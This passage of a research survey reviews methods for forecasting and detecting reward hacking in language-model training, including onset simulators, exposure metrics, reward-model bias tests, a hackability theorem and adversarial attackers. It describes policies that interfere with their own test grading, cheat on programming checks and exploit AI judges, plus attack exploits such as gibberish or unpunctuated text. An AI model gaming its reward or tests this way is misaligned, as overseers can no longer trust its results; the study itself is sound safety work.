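They collected 325 real runs with 33 recipes on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, a response could interfere with its own grading. In 20 runs, it could earn the reward by matching the examples in the prompt without solving the problem. In the first kind of run, hacking includes failed attempts and working solutions that also weaken their own tests. The onset therefore shows when the behaviour becomes dominant, but the true reward may not have fallen by then.

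### How accurate the simulator is

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model, all with the same recipe, then used it to forecast the outcomes of eight recipes on the larger model. For each of the eight, they made a rival forecast from five of the recipe's ten real runs and tested both forecasts on the other five.

| Forecast | Error in median onset | Loss on the early onsets | Rank correlation across recipes |
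|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.079 | 0.85 |
| Five real runs | 23.5% | 0.083 | 0.67 |

A simulation can beat real runs of the same recipe because five runs give only a noisy median. The middle column covers the step that 80% of runs pass without reaching onset, which matters more than the median to a developer deciding how long it is safe to train. On that measure SimHack was hardly better than five real runs, and with 32 responses per prompt it was much worse, with a loss of 0.144 compared with 0.038.

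One of the eight recipes had a lower learning rate, and both methods forecast its median onset with an error of exactly zero. This is probably because most runs never reached onset, so the real and predicted medians were both the final step. Forecasting that a run will stay below the threshold is useful, but it doesn't show how accurately a method predicts the timing of onset. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs.

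The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Before training, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. This produced about a million responses, roughly twenty times as many as an average run of the larger model with default settings. A developer can reuse these responses for every recipe with the same base policy, so the method makes most sense for comparing many recipes.

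The researchers used the simulator to compare curricula, which are orders in which to present the problems. They designed several by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained on those and on four standard ones. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the four chosen curricula. Across all eight, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79. But they didn't train on the designs that did worse in simulation, so some of the delay may be due to good design by hand rather than to selection with the simulator.

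Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier reward hacking than many of the alternatives. This fits the competing-gradients account, since the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few correct responses can compete with the exploit. Reward hacking also started earlier with more responses per prompt, probably because the policy found the exploit sooner.

The training algorithm can also affect how much reward hacking occurs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with two related methods, DAPO and RLOO, on the same flawed reward. With a 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO led to far less hacking than either. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO had the lowest hacking rate, 45.5%, but GRPO was about as resistant.

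SimHack forecasts when a known exploit will become dominant, but not which exploit a policy will find. It requires an existing detector for the behaviour and reference runs from the same environment and pool of problems. The simulator's learned values are specific to individual problems, so it has none for new problems.

### Why starting frequency predicts onset in only one of the studies

In the keyword experiment, words that were more common at the start generally took over sooner. Deng and colleagues found the opposite in some comparisons of starting policies, where the policy that hacked more before training reached onset later. Several differences in design could explain the conflicting results.

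Prime Intellect compared words within one model, one prompt and one training recipe, and in the forest stories no visible checks competed with the hidden word. The words' starting frequencies covered a 500-fold range, wide enough for a trend to be visible despite considerable noise. Policies that hack at different rates may also differ in how many problems they can solve honestly, and correct solutions compete with the exploit.

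The keyword also earned its reward every time. In the programming runs, an attempt to interfere with the grading counts towards the starting rate even if it fails, but training doesn't reinforce failed attempts. Wu and Tang's models hacked often but unsuccessfully at first, which would give them a high starting rate without hacking taking over immediately. A category's overall frequency can also hide differences between the behaviours in it. When responses only had to match the examples in the prompt, most that matched without solving the problem were ordinary faulty code. Deliberate shortcuts were much rarer but eventually dominated.

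Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine frequency and success in one number, which they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge accepts it

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with AI judges as the only source of reward. The exploits were 14 kinds of empty or evasive answers that such judges sometimes accept. The base policy produced these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which was too rare to study, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce each kind at one of three rates.

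The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the main runs. The first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure in all 12, the one the judge accepted most often in 6, and the most frequent one in only 2. In six further runs, just two patterns were made more common, chosen so that exposure predicted a different winner from either frequency or acceptance, and the forecasts were recorded before training. Exposure predicted the winning pattern in all six. In two of those runs, the winning pattern was less common than its rival, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

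The number of steps to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as one would expect if a takeover needs a fixed number of rewarded responses. The keyword results don't follow this rule. "Forgotten" was five times as common as "midnight", but "midnight" took only 1.6 times as long. "Copper" took over from an exposure of 0.4, while no pattern below 1.92 spread in the 300-step main runs of Lyu and colleagues. Prime Intellect used a learning rate a hundred times as high, so a few early rewards may have been enough to start rapid growth. A threshold measured with one training recipe may therefore be useless for another.

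The effect of exposure also depends on how difficult the problems are. The runs came in pairs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the base policy. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in 7 of 12 pairs and never on the easy ones, even at exposures up to 9.4. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem.

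Starting exposure doesn't predict what happens after one exploit has spread to most responses. Another exploit can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often. In several runs, a second exploit with a lower starting exposure replaced the first in this way.

### Estimating exploits that are too rare to sample

All of these methods need an estimate of how often the base policy hacks, which is hard to get for behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. In a 2026 study, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried *importance sampling*, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words likely to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and weighted each exploit by

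(probability that the model would write those words) ÷ (probability that their source would)

The source was a copy of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning. If the source is a thousand times as likely as the model to write the opening words, an exploit that follows them counts as a thousandth of an exploit.

They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it learned to exploit flawed checkers of programming problems.

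| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Up to step 15, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, so a developer who relied on one could wrongly declare a run safe. By step 76, they were impossibly high. Early exploits mostly looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of them followed reasoning with no words about exploiting anything, so openings about cheating missed the most common way exploits arose.

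The estimate's trend was more useful than its level. EleutherAI measured how fast the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and used this to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit the model went on to learn had a steeper rise than one it didn't learn. It was 0.90 at the earliest cutoff and 1.00 at the next. Predictions based on the probability the model assigned to example exploits scored no better than guessing.

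The researchers warn that the test was easy. It included six exploits that the model learned and ten that it didn't, but eight of those ten came from control models that had never trained on exploits, so the trend mostly separated models that practised exploiting from models that didn't. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies examples and doesn't have to discover anything through reward. In EleutherAI's earlier project, *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly or not at all from reward training unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS-20B used new ones about 25% of the time without being asked, and Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5% of the time.

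Developers can use trends across checkpoints as a warning only once training has begun. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested such a warning in actual reward training. At each checkpoint they showed the model a fixed set of wrong programs that pass an incomplete test suite, and asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how. The model's score was how often it got all three right. This score passed 35% about 40 steps before hacking became sustained. When the score was high and the hacking rate was below 5%, the model was hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. When the score was low but the model already hacked 15 to 30% of the time, the later rate was only 25%.

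## Testing a reward model for known spurious features

The simulations and exposure counts in the previous section start from a known exploit. One way to find candidates is to test whether a reward model gives extra reward for features that have inflated scores before, such as length, bold text, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Many are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that mark bold text. It is harder to show that the reward model rewards the feature itself and not something that tends to come with it.

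### Raw correlation and regression

The simplest test is to score many responses and see whether the score rises with the feature. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) did this with 4,000 responses and found a strong correlation between reward and length. But longer responses may score higher simply because they are better.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of eight responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each good response 1 and each bad response 0, regardless of length.

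| | Long | Short | Reward of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad responses | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Length and reward have a correlation of 0.5, and long responses receive 0.5 more reward on average than short ones. But length has no effect when quality is held fixed, because long and short responses receive the same reward both among good responses and among bad ones.

The raw correlation in this policy's own samples is still the right figure for forecasting how long its responses will become. If training removes all the bad responses, three quarters of the remaining responses will be long, up from half. This isn't reward hacking, because quality also rises and padding a bad answer wouldn't raise its reward. To find out whether padding raises reward, a developer needs to compare responses of equal quality. A raw correlation measured in text from another source may be useless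 for both purposes.

Regression extends this comparison to many features at once by fitting the reward as a weighted sum of quality and the features. In the example, quality gets a coefficient of 1 and length gets 0. Errors in measuring quality can bias these coefficients. If graders mislabel a random quarter of the responses, with enough data the regression gives quality and length a coefficient of 0.4 each, although the reward model still ignores length.

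Some reward models are weighted sums of features, so a developer can read the coefficients. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted one to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model, which judged responses by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Sycophancy got a positive coefficient, even though the constitution discourages it. A larger penalty on sycophancy made ratings of a piece of content depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. This method only works for features that are included in the sum.

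### Pairs that differ in one feature

Comparing two versions of the same response removes the need to measure quality. A language model can write the second version, but it tends to change other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. In one case GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by two points.

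Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original feature, and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the reward stayed at −5.6, so the comparison gives the correct effect, zero. The method is valid if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the feature. Reber and colleagues applied it to several leading reward models and found effects of length much smaller than the raw gaps. They didn't train a policy, and they consider it unclear how such effects carry over to one.

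Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with pairs of this kind. To test for length bias, they padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, then compared each version with a wrong solution of ordinary length. An older reward model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. A forecast based on the findings of 2023 would have got the direction of the bias wrong for these newer models.

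To test for a bias toward confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. To test for a bias toward agreement, they took only questions that a reward model got right on its own and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models favored the user's answer in 24 to 63% of cases.

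### RewardHackBench

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, the largest of these tests for professional writing. It has 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and the bad answers follow 13 patterns. Eight patterns concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to add one flaw, and three law students checked the pairs. The flawed answers are only 1% longer on average, so length can't explain much of a reward model's preference between the two. The other five patterns come from LLMBar, an existing test.

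A reward model passes a pair if it gives the good answer the higher score, so guessing would pass half the pairs. The table shows the lowest and highest pass rates among eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

| Pattern | What the bad answer does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 34% | 98% |
| Legalese padding | Uses heavier legal jargon | 61% | 87% |
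| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support it | 46% | 96% |
| Missing elements | Omits part of a legal test | 46% | 79% |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong side | 87% | 100% |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning to suit the user | 51% | 99% |
| Safety disclaimers | Gives disclaimers in place of an answer | 64% | 99% |
| Hedge stripping | Drops words such as "likely" | 21% | 77% |
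| Neighbor drift | Answers a similar question | 45% | 90% |
| Instruction drift | Follows an altered instruction | 43% | 96% |
| Confident errors | States false facts fluently | 62% | 81% |
| Subtle errors | Has flaws under a polished surface | 88% | 95% |
| Crafted distractors | Is engaging but ignores the instruction | 43% | 87% |

Overall pass rates ran from 68 to 84%, but a single model's rate could vary widely between types of pair. GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, passed 99% of the disclaimer pairs and 21% of the hedge-stripping pairs. Larger models didn't always do better, since an 8-billion-parameter model had the best average and the largest model came third. No model passed more than 79% of the pairs with a missing element or more than 77% of those with stripped hedges. The difficulty with hedges fits what Fein and colleagues found, and of the weaknesses here it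 comes closest to one that a developer could expect without testing.

The pairs aren't perfectly matched. In the published example, a tenant asks about an eviction and what steps to take. The good answer tells the tenant to file a timely response in court and attend the hearings. The bad answer adds invented citations and leaves out those steps, so a reward model could pass the pair even if the citations don't affect its score. A failed pair shows only that the reward model scores a certain bad answer too highly. GPT-5-mini wrote those answers on request, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would write anything similar.

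### Changing the reward model from inside

Stronger evidence comes from removing a feature's representation inside the reward model and checking whether the bias disappears. These reward models turn each response into a long list of numbers, h, and compute the score as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights called the *reward head*. Liu and colleagues take pairs that a reward model fails and subtract h for the good answer from h for the bad one. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that stands for the flaw. For a single flaw, the edited head is

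w_new = w − α(w · v)v

At α = 1, moving along v no longer changes the score. For several flaws, the method removes the part of w that lies in the space spanned by all the flaws' directions.

They edited each reward model for the three or four legal patterns it had handled worst. They report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on those patterns, although their results for the individual models average about 24. Fine-tuning the reward models on the same pairs helped much less. On the patterns they hadn't targeted, five models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points. Removing only a direction for general polish and elaboration had almost no effect on average, so the flaws aren't only stylistic.

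Liu and colleagues chose values of α from 1.1 to 2.5. Any value above 1 turns the old bonus into a penalty. At 2.5, a flaw that used to add one point through this direction subtracts 1.5. The edited models may therefore give lower scores to good answers that share some of the flaw's features, such as a justifiably firm conclusion. Training a policy on an edited model would show whether this matters, but they didn't do this.

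Fein and colleagues remove directions from h instead of from w, which has the same effect on a linear score. This reduced the length and hedging biases. It didn't work for agreement, because any edit that stopped the reward models from siding with users who were wrong also made them side less with users who were right. A simple edit can't separate the two kinds of agreement if the reward model represents them in nearly the same way. They didn't train a policy either, but they tried best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, where removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, averaged over the five reward models.

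### Reading risks off the weights

Inspecting a reward model's weights and listing the risks would take even less work. Nadaf tested one version of this idea on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers with two components per layer, and h is the sum of the input and the outputs of those 64 components. *Component attribution* therefore splits the score exactly into one contribution per component. *Activation patching* instead measures a component's causal effect. It replaces the component's output on a good response with its output on a bad one, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in score.

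Attribution and patching ranked the importance of components differently. The mean rank correlation between them was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, attribution ranked the last three feed-forward components highest, while the largest patching effects were in components of the first two layers.

For example, suppose an early component adds only 0.1 to the score directly, but two later components read its output and add 2 each. Attribution ranks the early component last, but removing it lowers the score by 4.1, more than removing either of the others. Nadaf suggests that late components have little causal effect because other paths compensate for them. This can't fully explain the result for the last component, since only a normalization step comes after it. That component may add about as much to bad responses as to good ones, in which case swapping its outputs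 between them changes little.

The correlations come from three pairs per model, so the exact values mean little. But the same study gives a second reason not to infer risks from weights. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts and measured how closely each one aligned with Skywork's reward head. In a test of only two pairs, Skywork scored sycophantic responses far lower than the alternatives, even though the direction for agreement was the most closely aligned of the six, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The directions for confidence and hedging, which are roughly opposites, also both aligned with the reward head, at 0.26 and 0.25. The directions probably share something general, such as fluency.

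Nadaf also added each direction to the model's internal state, and the score rose linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was 2.8 to 3.0 times the first measure, so this experiment is close to a repeat of it. Finding a direction in the weights is a reason to test that feature with matched pairs, but it doesn't identify a risk on its own.

### Correlations among attribute scores

Some reward models score several attributes separately, which shows how the attributes vary together. The best-known public ratings come from Nvidia, whose annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, first for *HelpSteer* (2023) and then for a second dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

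| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness nearly vanished from the first dataset to the second. Multiplying each attribute's correlation with helpfulness by the two standard deviations gives its covariance, which fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for verbosity and rose from 0.83 to 1.52 for correctness. Different models wrote the second set of responses, and its annotators worked under stricter checks, so either change could be the cause. Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness partly because nearly all the newer responses were coherent. These figures therefore apply only to the responses and raters they were measured on, and they also pool all prompts together.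 The HelpSteer2 team trained language models with its reward models but did not test a forecast from these correlations.

A reward model can score two attributes separately without measuring them separately. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has separate scores for correctness and verbosity. If the correctness score measured only correctness, it would be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, whether or not the right answer was padded. This held in simpler cases, but the model missed subtle errors in mathematics and code.

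### Taking length out of the reward

ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced, has 19 scores, most of them highly correlated with verbosity. A second network looks at the prompt and decides how much weight each score gets. The weights can't be negative, so they can't cancel a preference shared by most of the scores. The developers therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

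adjusted score = score − λ · verbosity

They chose λ so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. They tested the adjusted score on pairs of responses and didn't train a policy.

The correction is exact only for the reference data. Suppose that in those data a score and verbosity each have a standard deviation of 1 and an ordinary correlation of 0.6, so λ = 0.6. If they correlate at only 0.3 in a policy's own samples, the adjusted score has a covariance of −0.3 with verbosity, and training on it will make responses less verbose.

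In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a published method that removes the effect of length from rewards after scoring. Pooled across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were larger in magnitude than before. On mathematics problems, the within-prompt correlations were positive instead.

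They also trained policies, using GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a length penalty added to the reward. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither changed in the runs without a penalty. Confidence probably rose because hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them.

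Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can rule out such side effects, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. They construct four starting policies with identical test results and show that the same correction succeeds for one and does harm for another. They recommend running best-of-N or a short training run from at least two different policies, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. None of the 30 papers they surveyed on correcting biases reported enough to show that the bias hadn't simply moved.

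An earlier paper, *ODIN* (2024), separates length from quality while training the reward model. One output learns to predict length and the other quality, and only the quality output is used to reward the policy. *ODIN* trained policies this way, and *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method under harder conditions. It trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data and scored the policy with a larger reward model. With ODIN, those scores fell during training, so removing length wasn't enough in this test.

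Zhang and colleagues trained one network to predict both which response people prefer and the five HelpSteer2 ratings. This raised the judge's scores more than any rival method did, both in PPO training and in best-of-N selection with N up to 405. The preference output did about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, so the benefit seems to come from what the network learns and not from adding up more scores. When they trained the two parts as separate networks and averaged them, best-of-N results were worse than with an ordinary reward model. Using the preference output alone also avoids a plain average of the five ratings, which would reward a point of verbosity as much as a point of correctness.

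### Rebuilding a learned reward from simple features

If a reward model mostly rewards a few simple features, a formula made from those features should be able to replace it in training. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained policies with PPO on several formulas and checked every 500 steps whether the responses also scored higher on a strong learned reward model, their stand-in for the true reward.

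When length was the only reward used in training, the learned reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then kept falling. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) reported more favourable results from training on length alone, but for at most 400 steps. Both findings can be right, since those runs would have ended before the decline began.

Kim and Seo then multiplied length by the share of three-word sequences that are unique. A policy that writes its answer out twice doubles the length but roughly halves the unique share, so repetition no longer increases the product. Adding new but irrelevant material still increases it, and the learned reward again fell eventually, though by less. Multiplying by a measure of how relevant the response is to the question prevented most of the decline.

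The formula that worked best rewarded length only for open-ended questions. For questions with a definite answer, it rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead, and the learned reward then rose throughout training on both datasets. Rewarding relevance without length failed in much the same way as rewarding length alone.

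## Searching for exploits that nobody has named

A test for length bias won't reveal that a reward model gives higher scores to answers with missing punctuation. The covariance rule has the same weakness, because someone has to choose the attributes to measure. Researchers looking for known biases also come across new ones. Fein and colleagues, for example, found biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models.

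Some researchers therefore search for exploits without a list of known ones. Some train a model to attack the reward model. Others extract features from preference data and reward scores, then have a language model describe those features.

### Why some exploit almost always exists

The case for searching starts from a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If the set of possible policies contains an *open set*, any two *non-trivial* rewards are hackable unless they rank all the policies in exactly the same order. A reward is non-trivial if it doesn't give every policy the same average. A set of policies is open if every small enough change to the action probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in the set.

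Suppose a policy can answer a problem with a complete solution, a partial solution or irrelevant text. The designers value these at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reward gives them 1, 0.8 and 0. The reward ranks the three kinds of answer correctly, but it can still rank policies incorrectly. A policy that always gives partial solutions averages 0.8 on the reward and 0.5 on the designers' values. A policy that gives complete solutions 65% of the time and irrelevant text otherwise averages 0.65 on both. The first policy therefore earns more reward, even though the designers would prefer the second.

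The proof is simplest for policies that can choose at random between whole strategies. For any given policy, some mixture of the best and worst policies has the same true reward, and some mixture has the same proxy reward. For the policy that always gives partial solutions, the first mixture contains 50% complete solutions and the second contains 80%. Whenever the two mixtures differ, the one halfway between them produces a reversal. In this example, the halfway mixture contains 65% complete solutions, so it has a higher true reward than the partial-solution policy but a lower proxy reward. If there are no reversals, the two mixtures must be the same for every policy, so the proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does.

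*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem in another way. If a small change to some policy raises one reward and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change form a reversal. If no such change exists anywhere in the open set, the two rewards must rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, because the set of these policies also contains an open set. The same is true of the set of policies within a given KL divergence of a base policy that gives every response some probability.

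A finite set of policies can be an exception. Suppose the policy in the example must always give the same kind of answer, so only three policies are possible. A reward of 1 for complete solutions and 0 for everything else then never reverses the designers' ranking, although it does not distinguish partial solutions from irrelevant text. Skalse and colleagues stated that for any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true one.

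*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this statement by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Visit counts record how often each policy takes each action in each situation. The condition is necessary because the visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and two non-trivial rewards either agree about which of the two policies is better, which makes them equivalent, or disagree, which makes them hackable. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight, and it doesn't affect the theorem about open sets.

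The theorem may not strictly apply to a language model, which can represent only a small fraction of all policies because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. But a reversal needs only two policies, and a model can produce a reversal if it can vary how often it gives the three kinds of answer above.

The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists but doesn't identify the behaviour that causes it, so a developer who wants to know what an exploit looks like has to search for it. The reversal may be tiny, or it may involve policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should measure hackability in proportion to the chance of encountering the policies involved during training.

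### Training a model to attack the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. If a response beats the starting model's average score on the target, the attacker earns

target's score − λ · second model's score

Any other response gets a lower reward. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and tried values of λ between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 on the target and 0 on the second model gets 3. The attacker therefore gains more from writing text that the second model scores very low than from raising the target's score further.

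The researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge the results. An attack succeeded if the judges preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower. For comparison, the researchers also trained ordinary policies for three times the duration that gave the best results.

| Reward model | Success of the attacker | Success of the overtrained policy | What the attacker found |
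|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | Text without punctuation |

The attacker wrote many successful responses but seems to have found few kinds of exploit. Bukharin and colleagues describe one kind for each reward model. When they added successful attacks to a reward model's training data as examples of bad responses, about 1,000 worked best. They suspect that adding more made the results worse because the examples were too similar. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so a developer can't simply reuse a list of exploits from someone else's search.

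After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded, although this rules out only the exploits that this kind of attack can find. Policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones, which suggests that the attacks have something in common with what policies exploit. But a simpler method, which uses responses to unrelated prompts as bad examples, also did well. Some of the benefit may come from showing the reward model any text unlike its usual data. Bukharin and colleagues don't report whether policies trained on the original reward models ever dropped their punctuation or inserted gibberish.

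Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that a reward model can serve as its own adversary and expose its failures without a hand-written list of attributes.

### An attacker that has to write plausible text

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains an attacker, the Hacker, alongside a detector, the Auditor. The Hacker earns

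reward + λ · log(A)

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The logarithm is close to zero when A is close to 1 and about −2.3 when A is 0.1, so being detected costs the Hacker reward. A penalty on KL divergence also keeps its writing close to that of the starting model, which makes gibberish an expensive strategy.

The Auditor looks at the reward model's internal representation of a response, not at the text. To learn, it needs examples of exploits, which the method picks out automatically by giving each of the Hacker's responses a score of

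(1 − C) · G

G is how far the reward for the Hacker's response exceeds the reward for the answer people preferred, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the Hacker's response differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer has a reward of 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's response 4, then G is 2. The score is then 1.8 if C is 0.1, which suggests an exploit, and zero if C is 1, which suggests a better answer.

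This procedure could in principle catch an exploit that nobody has named, but the experiments covered three exploits chosen in advance: sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on programming tests. Ordinary PPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised its sycophancy rate from 34% to 68%, its average response length from 142 to 341 tokens and its cheating rate from 4% to 57%. The experiments show that the method can suppress these known exploits, but they don't show that it can discover new ones.

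They also show how a forecast can miss an exploit from another domain. When a Hacker was trained only to cheat on programming tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36% to 59%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. A forecaster who studied only samples of code would have had no reason to measure agreement with users.

The Auditor's skill transferred less reliably. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing would give 0.5. An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. Scores were only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer to or from cheating on programming tests. The Auditor might well miss a new exploit that has little in common with the ones it trained on.

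The method can also miss exploits that come from flaws in the preference data. If annotators like flattery, a flattering response differs from the rejected answer in the preferred direction, so C is high and the method classifies the response as genuine.

### Finding features in preference data

Developers can look for such flaws in the preference data before training a reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers first convert both responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. Next, a language model reads the five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. A second model uses the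 description to label other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if these labels don't match its values. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length fixed.

Across five datasets, they found 47 features that predict which response people choose. Three outside researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. The table gives some examples.

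| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by users of a public website | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
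| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Few people would have thought to check sustainability. Judging from the examples, it appears to have been irrelevant to the prompts. The annotators probably didn't object to sustainability itself, since 75% of them described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalize the topic in general, even in answers where it matters.

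When used to predict which response people will choose, the 32 features give about two thirds of the improvement over guessing that a fitted reward model gives. The reward model must therefore use information that the features don't capture, so this list is incomplete too. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and programming problems, so the list doesn't cover exploits in those areas.

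Preference data can't reveal a preference for a feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair. If both responses always have normal punctuation, for example, the data don't show how to score unpunctuated text. The reward model still gives such text a score, which may be high. An attacker can find this kind of flaw even when analyzing the data would not reveal it.

Movva and colleagues tested one feature by swapping the labels in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs, so that refusing a harmful request counted as the better response, and then retraining a reward model. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%, without harming its performance elsewhere. For evidence about policies, they cite earlier studies, which found that training on LMArena data made models less safe and training on HH-RLHF made them more overconfident. Both results are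 consistent with the features, but researchers knew them before the features were found, so they don't count as forecasts.

### Finding features from reward scores

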